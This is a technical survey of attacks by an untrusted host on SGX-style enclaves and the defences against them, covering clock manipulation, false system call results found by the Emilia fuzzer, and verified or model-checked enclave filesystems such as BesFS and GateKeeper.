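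To detect tampering with the counter, Triad runs a thread in the enclave that continually checks the counter against the number of simple additions the processor completes. Bettinger and colleagues found this check very precise. In about five milliseconds the processor completed roughly 632,000 additions, and apart from two outliers the count varied by no more than ten. But the check cannot detect their attack, which corrupts the enclave's conversion of ticks into seconds without changing the counter.

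A fast clock also spreads to other machines. When a Triad enclave receives a timestamp later than its own, it adopts the later one so that time never goes backwards, so the whole group follows its fastest clock. In the experiment, two enclaves on honest hosts jumped ahead after contacting the compromised one, and did so again after each interruption.

A slow clock doesn't spread to other enclaves, but the host can keep it slow by not interrupting the enclave. Triad's enclaves check the time only after an interruption, and on the test machine most interruptions were 5.4 minutes apart. A clock losing 91 milliseconds per second could fall almost 30 seconds behind in that time.

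Bettinger and colleagues got these results from their own reimplementation of Triad, because they could not obtain the closed-source original. The original paper didn't fully specify the calibration, so the exact errors partly reflect choices made in the reimplementation. But the original design also adopts the latest timestamp, so the time from any fast clock would spread in the same way.

### Clocks that check one another

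*TriHaRd* repairs these weaknesses. Its enclaves calibrate against the time server over a much longer period, about 100 seconds, so that a short delay matters less. They compare clocks with one another but never adopt another enclave's time. An enclave also checks its clock after 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so the host can't avoid the checks by not interrupting it. It gives out timestamps only if its clock agrees with the time server and with enough of the other enclaves, and those enclaves must also confirm that its clock is correct.

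A host that wants to slow the clock must therefore interrupt the enclave before each check and move the counter forward to hide the accumulated error. *TriHaRd* limits this too, by treating any jump of more than 100 microseconds during an interruption as an attack. With a single jump before each check, the host could misstate the counter's rate by only 0.2 million ticks per second, compared with 291 million under Triad. At that rate the clock loses about 100 microseconds in 1.5 seconds, the most that one permitted jump can hide.

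In a test with one malicious host out of three, Bettinger and colleagues found that the attacked enclave's timestamps stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time. Under Triad, the corresponding clock lost 93 milliseconds every second. But the attack left the enclave able to give out timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the enclaves on honest hosts. For simplicity, the researchers changed the counter values in the enclave's own code rather than from a hostile operating system.

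The protection depends on fewer than half of the hosts being malicious. This seriously limits its use for a customer who rents every machine from one untrusted cloud provider, because the same administrators may control all the hosts. Spreading the enclaves across several providers would make the assumption more plausible, but *TriHaRd* is designed for enclaves that are close enough together to compare clocks quickly.

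Some hardware protects the counter itself. Bettinger and colleagues report that Intel's TDX detects when a hypervisor has shifted a virtual machine's counter and raises an error before the machine resumes. AMD's SEV-SNP has a similar feature, SecureTSC. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Secure TSC for AMD SEV SNP guests* (2023), Linux can use it instead of the clock the hypervisor normally supplies. Such a counter measures elapsed time, but the virtual machine must still get the date from another source.

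### Protocols that need no clock

Many programs use the time only to check that a message is new, and a random number can do that without a clock. The enclave generates the number with RDRAND, sends it to the other party, and accepts only an authenticated reply that contains it. The other party could not have produced that reply before receiving the number, so the enclave will reject a recording of an old one. The SSL server random works the same way, and it failed in Apache only because the operating system could make the server repeat it.

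A fresh number cannot show how long the reply took or whether a certificate has expired. Sometimes a remote party with a reliable clock can check the time instead. In the lease example, the storage system could number the leases in order and reject any write that carries an old number. A server with a slow clock might still treat its old lease as valid, but it could no longer change the data.

An enclave that must use timestamps can limit how many times it uses each one. T3E, a 2023 design that Bettinger and colleagues discuss, gets timestamps from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in the computer. The enclave may use each timestamp only a fixed number of times before it must wait for another. If the host delays the next timestamp, the program slows down, and its users may notice. The right limit is hard to choose because it depends on the program, the workload and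 the hardware. An attacker who owns the machine can also configure the TPM's clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow.

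## False lengths and descriptors in ordinary programs

Checkoway and Shacham built their attacks on `malloc` and Apache by hand. Cui and colleagues used a testing tool called Emilia to measure how often ordinary programs misuse false results from the kernel. In about 80 hours of testing, Emilia found 51 flaws through which a false result could corrupt memory. The flaws were in 16 of the 17 programs and libraries tested, and in the C library. In the most common flaw, the kernel falsely reports that it put more bytes in a buffer than the buffer can hold, and the program uses that number without checking it.

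### How Emilia tests a program

Emilia is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program many times with random or unusual data and watches for crashes. It keeps the program's input fixed and varies the values the kernel returns, whereas most fuzzers vary the input, such as files and command-line arguments.

Emilia can give a program false system call results without a malicious kernel. It is built on `strace`, a Linux utility that can stop a program whenever it enters or leaves a system call. Emilia lets the real kernel handle the call, replaces the result as the call returns, and then lets the program continue. If the program crashes, Linux saves a core dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment. Emilia keeps the dump if a bad memory access caused the crash.

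When a result includes a buffer, Emilia never writes more data than the size the program specified, on the assumption that a shielding runtime would copy no more than that into the enclave. Emilia intercepts system calls rather than the C library functions that make them, so it tests the C library along with the program. This is useful because many runtimes put an ordinary C library inside the enclave.

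If Emilia falsified every system call result, most programs would hit an error and stop early. Falsifying only the calls from a normal run, one at a time, would miss others, because a false result can lead the program to make new calls. For example, the web server Lighttpd uses `fstat` to look up a file's details, which normally succeeds. If Emilia reports a failure instead, Lighttpd writes a message to its error log, using a `write` call that the normal run never made. Emilia then runs the program again, gives the same false answer to `fstat`, and falsifies the result of `write` too. By repeating this process, it reaches deep into error-handling code that a program seldom runs on a working machine.

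Emilia distinguishes calls by their names and the chains of functions that led to them. A normal run of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, made 389 distinct calls by this measure. Cui and colleagues ran Emilia on OpenSSH 30 times for 20 hours each, reaching a median of 2,447 distinct calls. A simpler method that falsified every call after a certain point reached 790 in the same time.

Emilia tries random values, the largest and smallest values a result can hold, and values taken from the program's source code. If the source checks whether a result from `read` is less than 10, Emilia tries both 9 and 10 so that the program takes each branch. The source also supplies error codes that random guessing would be unlikely to find. For example, OpenSSH makes one of its `poll` calls only after `read` returns the error code meaning "try again".

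The random values vary in size because a very large number can hide a flaw. In one place, OpenSSH uses the length returned by `read` to enlarge one buffer and then to calculate an address in another. If the length is too large, the program cannot allocate the memory and never reaches the unsafe calculation.

Some calls return many values, such as `stat`, which describes a file and returns 14. Testing every combination of three choices for each value would take about 4.8 million runs, so Emilia changes only one value at a time, which takes 42. It can therefore miss a flaw that appears only when two values are false together.

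Emilia tests 194 Linux system calls. It leaves out 40 that ordinary programs rarely use. It also leaves out 74 that manage memory, threads and signals, because runtimes usually handle these themselves. It therefore does not test the `mmap` and `brk` attacks on `malloc`.

### The 51 flaws and their five classes

The programs ranged in size from the compression library zlib, with about 18,000 lines of code, to the Chromium browser, with 21 million. Only wolfSSH, a small library for secure login, had no flaws. The database Redis had the most, with nine. Apache and the C library had seven each, and libreadline, which handles command-line editing, had six. A flaw in a library can affect every program that uses it, including a machine-learning server.

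Cui and colleagues sorted the flaws by what determines whether the kernel's result is correct:

| Class | What a correct result depends on | Flaws | System calls involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed rules for the call | 1 | `accept` |
| Local | The arguments of the same call | 41 | `read` (27), `readlink` (7), seven others (1 each) |
| Stateful | The program's earlier calls | 6 | `epoll_wait` |
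| External | Something outside the program, such as a file that others can change | 2 | `fstat`, `lseek` |
| Unauthenticated channel | Data that another part of the program sent | 1 | `read` |

A call that returns several values can appear in more than one class. For instance, `epoll_wait` returns a number of events, which must not exceed the maximum the program requested. It also returns data that the program supplied in an earlier call.

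### Lengths that exceed the buffer

A flaw in OpenSSH is typical of the local class. The program calls `readlink` to find out which file a symbolic link points to. The kernel puts the file's path in a buffer and returns the path's length. Since the kernel does not mark the end of the text, OpenSSH adds a zero byte there itself. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
len = readlink(path, buf, sizeof(buf) - 1);
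if (len == -1)
    return error;
buf[len] = '\0';
```

The second argument is the buffer, and the third is the maximum number of bytes it may receive, which leaves one byte for the zero. An honest kernel never returns a length above this maximum, but a malicious one can return any number, and OpenSSH then writes a zero that far past the start of the buffer. The kernel can't choose the value written, but Cui (2020) points out in *Detect Iago Vulnerabilities in Legacy Code with Reverse Syscall Fuzzing*, an earlier account of the same work, that a zero could switch off a true-or-false setting stored nearby.

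One line, placed just before the last, removes the flaw:

```c
if (len < 0 || len > sizeof(buf) - 1) abort();
```

A shielding runtime can make the same comparison for every program it protects, because the program passes the size limit as an argument to the call.

False lengths can also leak data. In an example from Cui, a program reads a file into a buffer, then uses the length that `read` returned to decide how many bytes to send over the network. If that length is too large, the program also sends whatever it has stored after the buffer, which might be a secret.

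Returned lengths cause many of the flaws because programs commonly use them to access the buffer passed to the call. A program may use the length to write a terminating zero, copy the contents, or step through a list of items. Results unrelated to a position in memory are much less likely to corrupt a pointer.

### Descriptors used as array positions

Because file descriptors are small integers, programs often use them as indexes into an array of details about open connections. Redis does this with the descriptor returned by `accept`, the call that accepts a new network connection. It first checks that the descriptor is not −1, which signals an error, and that it is less than the size of the array.

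These checks are not enough, because Redis can receive negative numbers other than −1. When a system call fails, the kernel returns a negative error code, and the C library stores the code separately and gives the program −1. But the library does this only for codes down to −4095, because no genuine code is lower. If the kernel returns −5000, the library passes it on unchanged. Redis accepts the number because it is not −1 and is less than the array's length, and then writes to memory before the start of the array. This is the one static flaw, and a runtime could prevent it by checking negative results against a list of valid error codes.

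The flaw in Lighttpd is harder to check for. A server with many connections uses `epoll_wait` to learn which ones are ready. It first registers each connection with `epoll_ctl`, attaching data of its choice, and `epoll_wait` returns that data when the connection is ready. Lighttpd attaches the connection's descriptor. When `epoll_wait` returns the descriptor, Lighttpd uses it to find the connection's record in an array, then calls the function whose address is in that record.

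Lighttpd checks that the array entry for a descriptor isn't empty and that the record it points to contains the same descriptor, but not that the descriptor lies within the array. The array is at a lower address than the buffer that receives the results of `epoll_wait`. Cui and colleagues found that if the kernel returned descriptor 4100, Lighttpd would look for the array entry inside that buffer, which the kernel had just filled. The kernel could put a pointer there to a false record, also in the buffer, that contained 4100 and an address of its choice. Both checks would then pass, and Lighttpd would run the code at that address. To do this, the kernel has to know where the program's data is in memory.

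A range check in Lighttpd would stop this attack, but the kernel could still return the descriptor of the wrong connection. The chat server Charybdis can't use a range check, because it stores a pointer in the record instead of a descriptor. To verify the returned data in either case, a runtime must track what the program attached to each connection. A library OS can do this as part of its normal work.

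Cui and colleagues prefer to change the program, because record-keeping adds to the code that must be trusted. They found that all six programs with this flaw could easily switch to an older call, such as `poll` or `select`. With `poll`, the program supplies its list of descriptors each time and the kernel only marks which ones are ready, so the program does not depend on the kernel to return stored data.

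### File sizes and internal messages

One of the two external flaws is in the C library code that reads `ld.so.cache`, a file listing where the system's shared libraries are. The code gets the file's size from `fstat` and maps that many bytes into memory. It then subtracts the length of the table at the front of the file to find how much data follows, and uses the result as a limit when checking later accesses.

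Suppose the table takes up 5,000 bytes and the kernel reports a file size of 4,000. Subtracting the table size from the file size should give −1,000, but the code stores the result as an unsigned 32-bit number, so it becomes 4,294,966,296. This limit is so high that almost any access passes the check, and the program may read memory beyond the file.

A runtime can't tell from earlier calls whether the reported size is correct, because another program might have changed the file. Cui and colleagues recommend protecting the size cryptographically, as runtimes already do with file contents. But the C library could prevent this error by comparing the two numbers before subtracting. The classes describe how hard it is to verify the kernel's result, and a result that is hard to verify can still be easy to use safely.

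The last class contains one flaw, in Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. One of its threads tells another which connection has timed out by sending the connection's number through a pipe, a channel the kernel provides. The second thread uses the number as an array index without checking it, so the kernel can change the number and cause an invalid memory access. Cui and colleagues normally exclude data that a program reads, but they include this case because both ends of the pipe belong to the same program.

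They suggest protecting such messages with cryptography. Since the two threads share the enclave's memory, Memcached could also leave the number there and use the pipe only as a wake-up signal.

### How many flaws a stateless check would stop

The static and local classes together account for 42 of the 51 flaws, or 82.4%. A runtime can detect false results in these classes with stateless checks. Someone has to work out the rules for these checks from the operating system's documentation or source code, but only once for each version. Even so, most of the six runtimes and enclave programs that Cui and colleagues reviewed made these checks incompletely or not at all.

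The documentation for `accept` allows the kernel to return an address length greater than the space the program provided, to show that the address was truncated. A runtime that rejected every oversized length would therefore stop some programs even when the kernel is behaving correctly. Cui did not count a program's mishandling of such lengths as an Iago vulnerability, because it can cause trouble without any attack.

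The 82.4% figure also covers only the flaws that Emilia found, and Emilia's method probably favours the local class. Extreme and random numbers readily expose an unchecked length, but a stateful flaw may require a plausible value that is wrong only because of what happened earlier. The 74 excluded calls also include `mmap`, which needs a stateful check. The result supports adding stateless checks first, but it doesn't show that they would stop 82.4% of all Iago attacks.

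### What the count leaves out

The total of 51 is a minimum for these programs, because Emilia tested each one with a fixed input. False results can push a program into new error-handling code, but they can't make it use a feature that the input doesn't trigger. This narrow coverage may largely explain why Emilia found only two flaws in Chromium's 21 million lines, compared with six in libreadline's 22,000. Cui and colleagues suggest combining Emilia with an ordinary fuzzer, which would supply new inputs.

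Emilia also looks only for corrupted pointers, and detects them only if the program crashes. A false length may cause no crash if it makes a program read or write the wrong part of its own valid memory. Emilia misses logic errors too. It was tested on Apache, but the 51 flaws do not include Apache's use of process numbers and the time as a source of randomness. Apache does not crash when the kernel repeats these values. Cui and colleagues say that such problems are hard to detect automatically.

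A crash does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Cui and colleagues worked out how the kernel could take control of Lighttpd and Charybdis, but Cui describes the flaws in general as potential vulnerabilities and leaves determining which are exploitable to further work.

The total also depends on human judgement. Emilia discards a core dump if it has already saved one with the same chain of function calls, but one flaw can still produce many dumps if the program reaches it by different routes. Two separate flaws can also crash at the same instruction in a shared copying function. Someone therefore had to examine the dumps and decide which had the same cause. Memcached produced a median of 55 distinct dumps per run, but only two flaws are listed under its name. Most of the dumps came from the C library's `fprintf` function, which mishandled a false result from `write`. The published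 list has no entry for `write` under the C library, so it's unclear how this flaw was counted.

The total also depends on definitions. Cui's earlier account reported 50 flaws in four classes. The later paper added the Memcached pipe and created a fifth class for it.

### A partial repeat with better values

GateKeeper, the 2022 system from Orenbach and colleagues, provides a partial check on Emilia's results. It contains a model of how a correct file system behaves, including the current size of each file and the program's position in it. From this model it generates values that would be wrong at that particular moment. For example, if a program asks for 100 bytes and only 40 remain in the file, a result of 60 is false even though it fits in the buffer. Orenbach and colleagues fed these values into Emilia and compared them with Emilia's own values on four programs, testing only calls related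 to files:

| Program | Original study, all tested calls | Repeat with Emilia's values, file calls only | Repeat with GateKeeper's values, file calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Memcached | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Redis | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| zlib | 2 | 1 | 2 |

GateKeeper's values exposed all nine flaws that Emilia's values did, plus three more in curl and zlib that Emilia's values missed.

The repeat study also shows that the totals for individual programs are not very stable. The restriction to file calls may explain why Redis fell from nine to one, but not why Memcached rose from two to four. The increase for curl may be partly due to the use of an older version. The two teams may also have counted flaws in the C library differently, since the original study listed those separately. The broad finding that these programs mishandle false results is therefore more reliable than any comparison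 between programs.

More recent work has mostly focused on software made for enclaves. TBouncer, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, tests runtimes such as Gramine and Occlum, so its results don't update the figures for ordinary programs.

Cui and colleagues report no fixes to any of the 17 programs. They mention repairs only to shielding runtimes, including Google's Asylo. Orenbach and colleagues repeated the work with the same versions of Redis, Memcached and zlib, so their results don't show whether the programs changed later.

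## False file results and the limits of file encryption

Cui and colleagues excluded file contents from their tests, but programs in an enclave keep their code, settings and data in files on the host's disk. The simplest attack is to change those files. In an example from Ports and Garfinkel, the operating system replaces a program on disk with code that prints the program's secret data. Encrypting and authenticating each file prevents this, but protects only the contents. The host still reports whether a file exists, which file a name refers to, how long the file is, and whether an operation succeeded.

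### Encrypting and authenticating each block

Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, uses a secret key to turn data into ciphertext and a short authentication tag. Someone without the key cannot change the ciphertext and produce a matching tag. The enclave holds the key, encrypts data before passing it to the host, and checks the tag on whatever the host returns. The check must happen inside the enclave, because the host could skip or fake a check outside it.

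Runtimes can divide a file into blocks and give each block its own tag, so that a program can change a few bytes without encrypting the whole file again. *BesFS* uses blocks of 4,096 bytes, with 4,000 for the contents and 96 for integrity data.

A valid tag shows that the enclave wrote a block, but not that the block belongs at this place in this file. If the enclave uses one key for everything, the host can answer a request for the third block with the seventh, or with a block from another file. BesFS detects such swaps by keeping a list of each file's blocks and their tags inside the enclave. Overshadow used a hash of each page of a file for the same purpose. It stored the hashes on the untrusted disk, protected by their own tag and a freshness counter. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) points out that tags stored beside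 the data cannot reveal that the host has restored an old copy of the whole disk.

### Genuine files under the wrong name

Ports and Garfinkel describe an attack on a web server that tries to open `index.html`, its front page. The operating system instead opens the file containing the server's private key. This attack could succeed in Overshadow if the operating system also replaced the hashes for `index.html` with those for the private-key file. The file would pass every check on its contents because it is genuine, and the server would send its private key to the visitor.

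Ports and Garfinkel proposed a small trusted process that records which hashes belong to each file name. Programs would consult it when they open a file, and update it when they create, rename or remove one. A simpler method stores a hash of the file's name in its header, so that trusted code can check it against the name the program requested. But this method cannot list the files in a directory.

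Orenbach and colleagues give an example involving a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file. A program requests a link, but the host creates a new file under the second name. If the new file starts with the same contents, reading either name returns correct data at first. But when the program changes the file under one name, the change does not appear under the other. A service that removes a former employee from its user list under one name and checks logins under the other would still let the employee in. To detect this attack, trusted code has to record that both names refer to the same file.

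### False errors, descriptors and sizes

*BesFS* illustrates false error codes with a program that casts votes in a service similar to Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. In each round, the program opens an encrypted log and adds its vote at the end. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
f = fopen(log_name, "a");
if (f == NULL && errno == ENOENT)
    f = create_log(log_name);
fwrite(vote, 1, vote_len, f);
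```

If `fopen` cannot open the file, it returns `NULL`, and `errno` holds the reason. `ENOENT` means the file does not exist, so the program creates an empty log. A malicious host can return `ENOENT` even though the log exists. The program then writes its vote in a new log that lacks the earlier votes. Encryption does not prevent this, because the host has not changed the contents of any file.

A runtime cannot detect a false `ENOENT` ("no such file") by checking it against a list of valid error codes, because `ENOENT` is a legitimate error for opening a file. The runtime needs a trusted record of which files exist. According to *BesFS*, two SGX runtimes, Panoply and Graphene-SGX (now Gramine), passed the error to the program without checking it. Google's Asylo replaced every error with the code for an interrupted call. This hid the false error, but it would also hide a true one, so a program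 whose log was missing would retry opening it instead of creating it.

The false error code is dangerous here because the voting program, unlike most programs, uses it to decide what to do next. The program loses track of its records but does not leak a secret.

A call that falsely reports success can be just as harmful. Orenbach and colleagues found that Graphene-SGX mishandled a false descriptor from `open`. For each open file, the runtime kept the authentication tags for the file's blocks in a record inside the enclave, and it used the host's descriptor to find that record. If a program opened two files and the host returned the same descriptor for both, the runtime used one record for both files.

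In their example, the program writes 100 bytes to each file. The runtime stores the tag for the second write as if the program had added another 100 bytes to the first file, and so corrupts the records it uses to protect the files. Orenbach and colleagues found the flaw by testing the runtime with 4,000 false results, and report that it led to an illegal memory access. A runtime can prevent this attack by rejecting any new descriptor that is already in use.

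The host can cut off the end of a file by reporting a false size. If a log has ten blocks and the host reports only eight, the program reads eight blocks with valid tags and stops, missing the latest entries. The enclave needs an authenticated record of the file's length to detect the truncation.

### What BesFS proves

BesFS keeps its own description of the filesystem inside the enclave and compares the host's answers with it. A mathematical proof, with every step checked by the Coq software, shows that this method detects any departure from correct behaviour in the operations it covers. The proof defines how an honest filesystem behaves and treats everything else as an attack, which removes the need to list every possible attack.

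The description, or state, contains:

- the paths of all files and directories
- an identifier, permissions and a size for each path
- the open files, with the current position in each
- the byte at each position in each file
- the location and contents of memory that the program obtained through `mmap`

In practice, BesFS leaves the encrypted file contents outside the enclave and keeps only the tags inside.

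A state is good if each path has its own identifier, every open file exists, no file is open twice, the position in an open file does not exceed the file's size, and every position within a file has contents.

Each of the 15 operations has a precondition and a transition rule, which relates the states before and after the operation. The precondition for `read` is that the file is open and contains the requested bytes. Its transition rule requires that the program receive the bytes recorded at the requested positions, the current position advance by the number of bytes read, and nothing else change.

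The first theorem concerns any operation *i* that takes the filesystem from state S to state S′. Write preᵢ for its precondition and τᵢ for its transition rule. Then:

S is good and preᵢ(S) holds ⇒ τᵢ(S, S′) holds and S′ is good

The filesystem starts empty, which is a good state. The second theorem, proved by induction, is that the state is still good after any sequence of operations. Programmers can therefore build other functions from the 15 operations without losing the guarantee. For example, the BesFS version of `fgets` reads a line of text by calling `read` for one character at a time until the end of the line.

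If an operation succeeds, the caller can trust that the result agrees with the trusted state and that the whole operation has taken effect in that state. If it returns an error, the caller can trust that the trusted state has not changed and that the error code identifies the condition that failed. BesFS stops the program if the host contradicts BesFS's own record. In the voting example, that record includes the log's path, so BesFS does not accept a report from the host that the log is missing.

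BesFS keeps the state unchanged after an error. For a `write`, it checks that the file is open and the position is valid, and prepares the change in its own copy of the records. It then calls the host to move to the right position and write the data. BesFS adopts the new state only if all five steps succeed. The host may still damage the data on disk, but the tags will reveal the damage when the program reads it.

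The final version of *BesFS*, published in 2020, reports 167 lemmas and two main theorems in 4,625 lines of Coq, although a table in the paper gives 3,676 lines for the definitions and proofs. The specification and proofs took about two person-years and exposed mistakes in the design. An early version required the current position to be less than the file's size, which ruled out zero, the only valid position in an empty file. An early version of `write` used the same name for two variables, which mixed up the position the caller requested with the file's current position.

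### The cost of BesFS and the limits of its proof

*BesFS* reports tests of Panoply with and without BesFS. With BesFS, file calls took 3.1 times as long on average, reads took 3.7 times as long, and creating and writing a file took 5.4 times as long. On IOZone, a standard file benchmark, the data rate fell by a factor of 4.8.

Most of this overhead comes from encryption. BesFS decrypts a whole block even when a program needs only one character, and it does not keep the decrypted block for the next read. The effect on a complete program depends on how often it uses files. OpenSSL and Tor slowed by less than 1%, because they read their settings once and then seldom use files. A database client that used files for each query slowed by 72.5%. The running time of ten image-recognition networks changed by only about 1%, because their original software already decrypted its input files.

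In the standard benchmarks, BesFS could protect 235,000 of 235,008 file calls. The other eight were calls to `rename` and to `fsync`, which forces data onto the disk. BesFS let the programs make these calls without protection. It could not support the H2O web server, whose threads duplicate file descriptors and use the same files at the same time. It also does not support symbolic links or check file modification times.

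The theorems assume that SGX protects the enclave's memory, that the encryption is sound and the host does not have the key, and that every call to the host eventually returns. They also do not cover the functions that choose numbers for new files and blocks. The proof only states what those functions must do, such as never choosing a number already in use.

A larger gap is that the proof does not cover the C code that runs. The researchers could not run the Coq version in an enclave, so they translated it by hand, line by line, into 1,449 lines of C and wrote another 724 lines to connect it to Panoply. A mistake in this code could break the guarantee even though the proof is correct. The researchers also tried an experimental compiler, CertiCoq, but its output was incomplete and crashed. They tested the handwritten version with 687 test cases and a set of false results from the host, and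 it detected all the false results.

Another limit is that the host could return old files after a restart. *BesFS* describes two calls that save and reload the trusted state, and claims that they prevent this. But the 15 operations in the specification do not include these calls, so the theorems do not prove the claim.

### Checking results against a model at run time

Orenbach and colleagues designed GateKeeper for developers who do not know how to write formal proofs. The developer models a service's correct behaviour in a small language similar to C, and GateKeeper's compiler turns the model into a validator. The validator is C code that runs inside the enclave, makes each call to the host and checks the result.

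The filesystem model records sizes, positions, each file's authentication tags, and which file each name and descriptor refers to. After a `read`, the validator checks that the returned number of bytes is not too large and updates the recorded position. It cannot compare the result with a single expected value, because an honest filesystem may return fewer bytes than the program requested.

The validator also detects the false link, but at a later read rather than when the host creates the wrong file. Its model records both names as the same file, so if the program changes the file under one name and then reads old data under the other, the tags do not match. Similarly, GateKeeper cannot immediately detect whether the host has discarded or corrupted data during a `write`; it only prevents the program from using the bad data later.

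A model can reject correct results or accept false ones, so Orenbach and colleagues test for both errors. They first run filesystem tests through the validator on an honest filesystem, where a failure means the model is too strict. The compiler also generates a mock, a working filesystem that may return any result the model permits. If a test fails on the mock, the model is too permissive. For example, if the model sets no upper limit on `read`, the mock might return 1,000 bytes from a 100-byte file.

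Orenbach and colleagues ran 21,068 tests from SibylFS, a test suite for Unix-like filesystems. All the tests finished, but the suite's checker rejected the results of 528. Most of these came from errors in FUSE, the software that connected the mock to the tests, and the researchers attributed none to an error in the model. They acknowledge that the FUSE errors could hide errors in the model, but did not investigate this possibility. Testing therefore gives weaker assurance about the rules than the BesFS proof does, but it exercises the C code that runs in the enclave.

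Orenbach and colleagues measured the overhead by adding the validator to Graphene-SGX. Reads and writes took less than 10% longer, and creating a file took about 60% longer because the validator had to check its path. The SQLite database ran at about the same speed. The researchers switched off GateKeeper's own check of file contents for these measurements because Graphene-SGX already encrypted and authenticated the files. The BesFS figures include encryption, so the two sets of measurements do not show which system is faster overall.

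The validator also assumes that nothing else changes the files. If another program makes a legitimate change, its filesystem model no longer matches the disk, and the validator cannot distinguish the change from an attack. Enclaves that share files must therefore send one another updates about changes over a trusted channel. The model supports only one thread.

### Moving the filesystem inside

A runtime can avoid many of these checks by running the filesystem in protected memory. Trusted code then finds the file for each name, records its size and chooses the correct error code. The host only stores and returns numbered blocks. Haven and SGX-LKL, another library OS, do this.

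Orenbach and colleagues object that running the filesystem inside the enclave adds a lot of trusted code. Ext4, the filesystem SGX-LKL normally uses, has about 36,000 lines of code, while GateKeeper's filesystem model, compiler and support library total 6,173, though the model lacks some of ext4's features. Orenbach and colleagues also note that ordinary backup tools on the host cannot copy individual files, because the host can access only blocks.

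Giantsidi and colleagues nevertheless put a complete filesystem inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system, ShieldZFS, modifies ZFS, a filesystem that already uses checksums to detect accidental damage. ShieldZFS keeps a short cryptographic summary of the current filesystem in protected memory and stores a copy with a service that runs in other TEEs. After a restart, it compares the disk with the latest summary, so an outdated copy of the disk fails the check. The overhead compared with ordinary ZFS was under 10% for most workloads. This is lower than the overhead of BesFS, but the two designs ran on different hardware and were compared with different baseline systems.

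### Files that change between check and use

With an ordinary `read`, the runtime copies the data into the enclave before the program uses it. A program can also map a file with `mmap`, which makes the contents appear at a range of memory addresses. If an enclave uses the host's mapping directly, the data stays outside the enclave, where the host can change it at any time. Overshadow avoided this problem by protecting the memory used for mapped files, but SGX protects only memory inside the enclave.

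A double fetch occurs when a program reads the same value twice from memory outside the enclave, which allows the host to change it between reads. Suppose a mapped file starts with the length of a record, and the program has a 256-byte buffer. The program reads a length of 200 and accepts it. It then reads the length again to copy the record, but the host has changed it to 5,000. The copy overwrites whatever follows the buffer. Authentication can fail in the same way if the program checks a block's tag while the block is outside the enclave and then reads the block again to use it.

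The enclave avoids this problem by first copying the block into its own memory. It then checks the tag and reads the length from that copy, which the host cannot change.

The order of checking and copying also matters when a program uses `mmap` to obtain new, zeroed memory. *BesFS* describes checking that the memory outside the enclave contains only zeros and then copying it in. As described, this order would let the host change the memory after the check but before the copy.

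The C library depends on those zeros when it releases memory. It treats the first eight bytes of the region as the size of a preceding piece of memory. If the host has put the number X there, the library also releases the X bytes before the region, which may still be in use. Checking the copy would prevent this, as would filling the enclave's memory with zeros instead of using the host's version.

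Copying a large mapped file takes time and enclave memory, even if the program uses only a small part of it. A runtime can reduce both by copying and checking each block when the program first uses it. But the copy doesn't include changes that other programs make later, and sharing those changes is sometimes the reason for mapping the file.

Some values, such as the number the kernel reads for a futex, cannot be moved entirely into the enclave. A futex is a Linux mechanism that lets a thread sleep until another thread wakes it, for example when a lock becomes free. The kernel reads a number in the program's memory to decide whether the thread should sleep, so that number must be outside the enclave. Orenbach and colleagues note that the host can change it without the enclave noticing. They keep a second copy inside the enclave and update both copies together, so the validator can check the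 host's behaviour against the protected copy.

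## How shielding runtimes handle a system call

BesFS and GateKeeper check the host's results for particular services, but a shielding runtime must handle every system call a program makes. It can forward a call to the host and check the result, or it can do most of the work inside the enclave and request a simpler operation from the host. Gramine, the library OS formerly called Graphene-SGX, combines the two. It tracks a program's open files itself but stores their contents in the host's filesystem.

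### A read call in Gramine

Suppose a program has opened an encrypted file and wants the 100 bytes that start at position 10,000. On ordinary Linux, the program would execute a special instruction to enter the kernel. In Gramine, it makes an ordinary function call to the library OS in the same enclave, as Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues explain in *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine*.

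The library OS first checks the program's own arguments. According to Gramine's *Manifest syntax*, it normally returns an error if the program's buffer is in an invalid region of memory. It also looks up the file descriptor and the current position in its own records, so the host cannot falsify either.

Gramine then works out which part of the host's file it needs. It stores an encrypted file in nodes of 4,096 bytes, and the first node holds information about the file and the first 3,072 bytes of its contents. Every other node holds either 4,096 bytes of contents or a table of keys and authentication tags for other nodes. Position 10,000 is 6,928 bytes past the contents in the first node, so it falls in the second contents node. This is the fourth node in the host's file, after the first node, a table and the first contents node, so Gramine needs the 4,096 bytes that start at position 12,288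 of the host's file.

If Gramine still has that node in its cache, which holds up to 48 nodes for each open file, it does not call the host. Otherwise it has to leave the enclave. The host cannot write to enclave memory, so Gramine reserves a buffer outside and stops if any part of that buffer overlaps the enclave. Untrusted code outside then makes a real system call, Linux puts the data in the buffer, and control returns to the enclave with a byte count or an error code.

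### The bounded copy

The data is still in memory that the host can change, and the byte count may be false. Gramine's function `sgx_copy_to_enclave` brings the data inside. In 2019, Kuvaiskii, in *[Pal/Linux-SGX] OCALL security hardening*, gave it a limit on the length. With shortened names for the two address tests, the new version is:

```c
if (usize > maxsize ||
    !outside_enclave(uptr, usize) ||
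    !inside_enclave(ptr, usize))
    return 0;
memcpy(ptr, uptr, usize);
return usize;
```

Trusted code supplies `ptr`, the destination in the enclave, and `maxsize`, the most it can hold. The source address `uptr` and the length `usize` may come from the host.

The first test rejects a length greater than the destination can hold. In the example the limit is 4,096, so a reported length of 5,000 fails. The second test rejects a source that is not entirely outside the enclave. Without it, the host could give the address of a secret key inside the enclave, and the enclave would copy the key into a buffer of file data, which the program might later send over the network. The third test rejects a destination that is not entirely inside the enclave, because the host could still change any data outside the enclave after the copy.

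The address tests must also handle sums that wrap around. Suppose a machine had only the addresses 0 to 99, with the enclave at 40 to 59, and the host gave a source at address 50 with a length of 60. The source should end at 110, but the sum wraps around to 10. A test that only checked whether the source ended before address 40 would accept it, even though it starts inside the enclave. The code in *enclave framework* rejects any address and length whose sum would wrap around before making this comparison.

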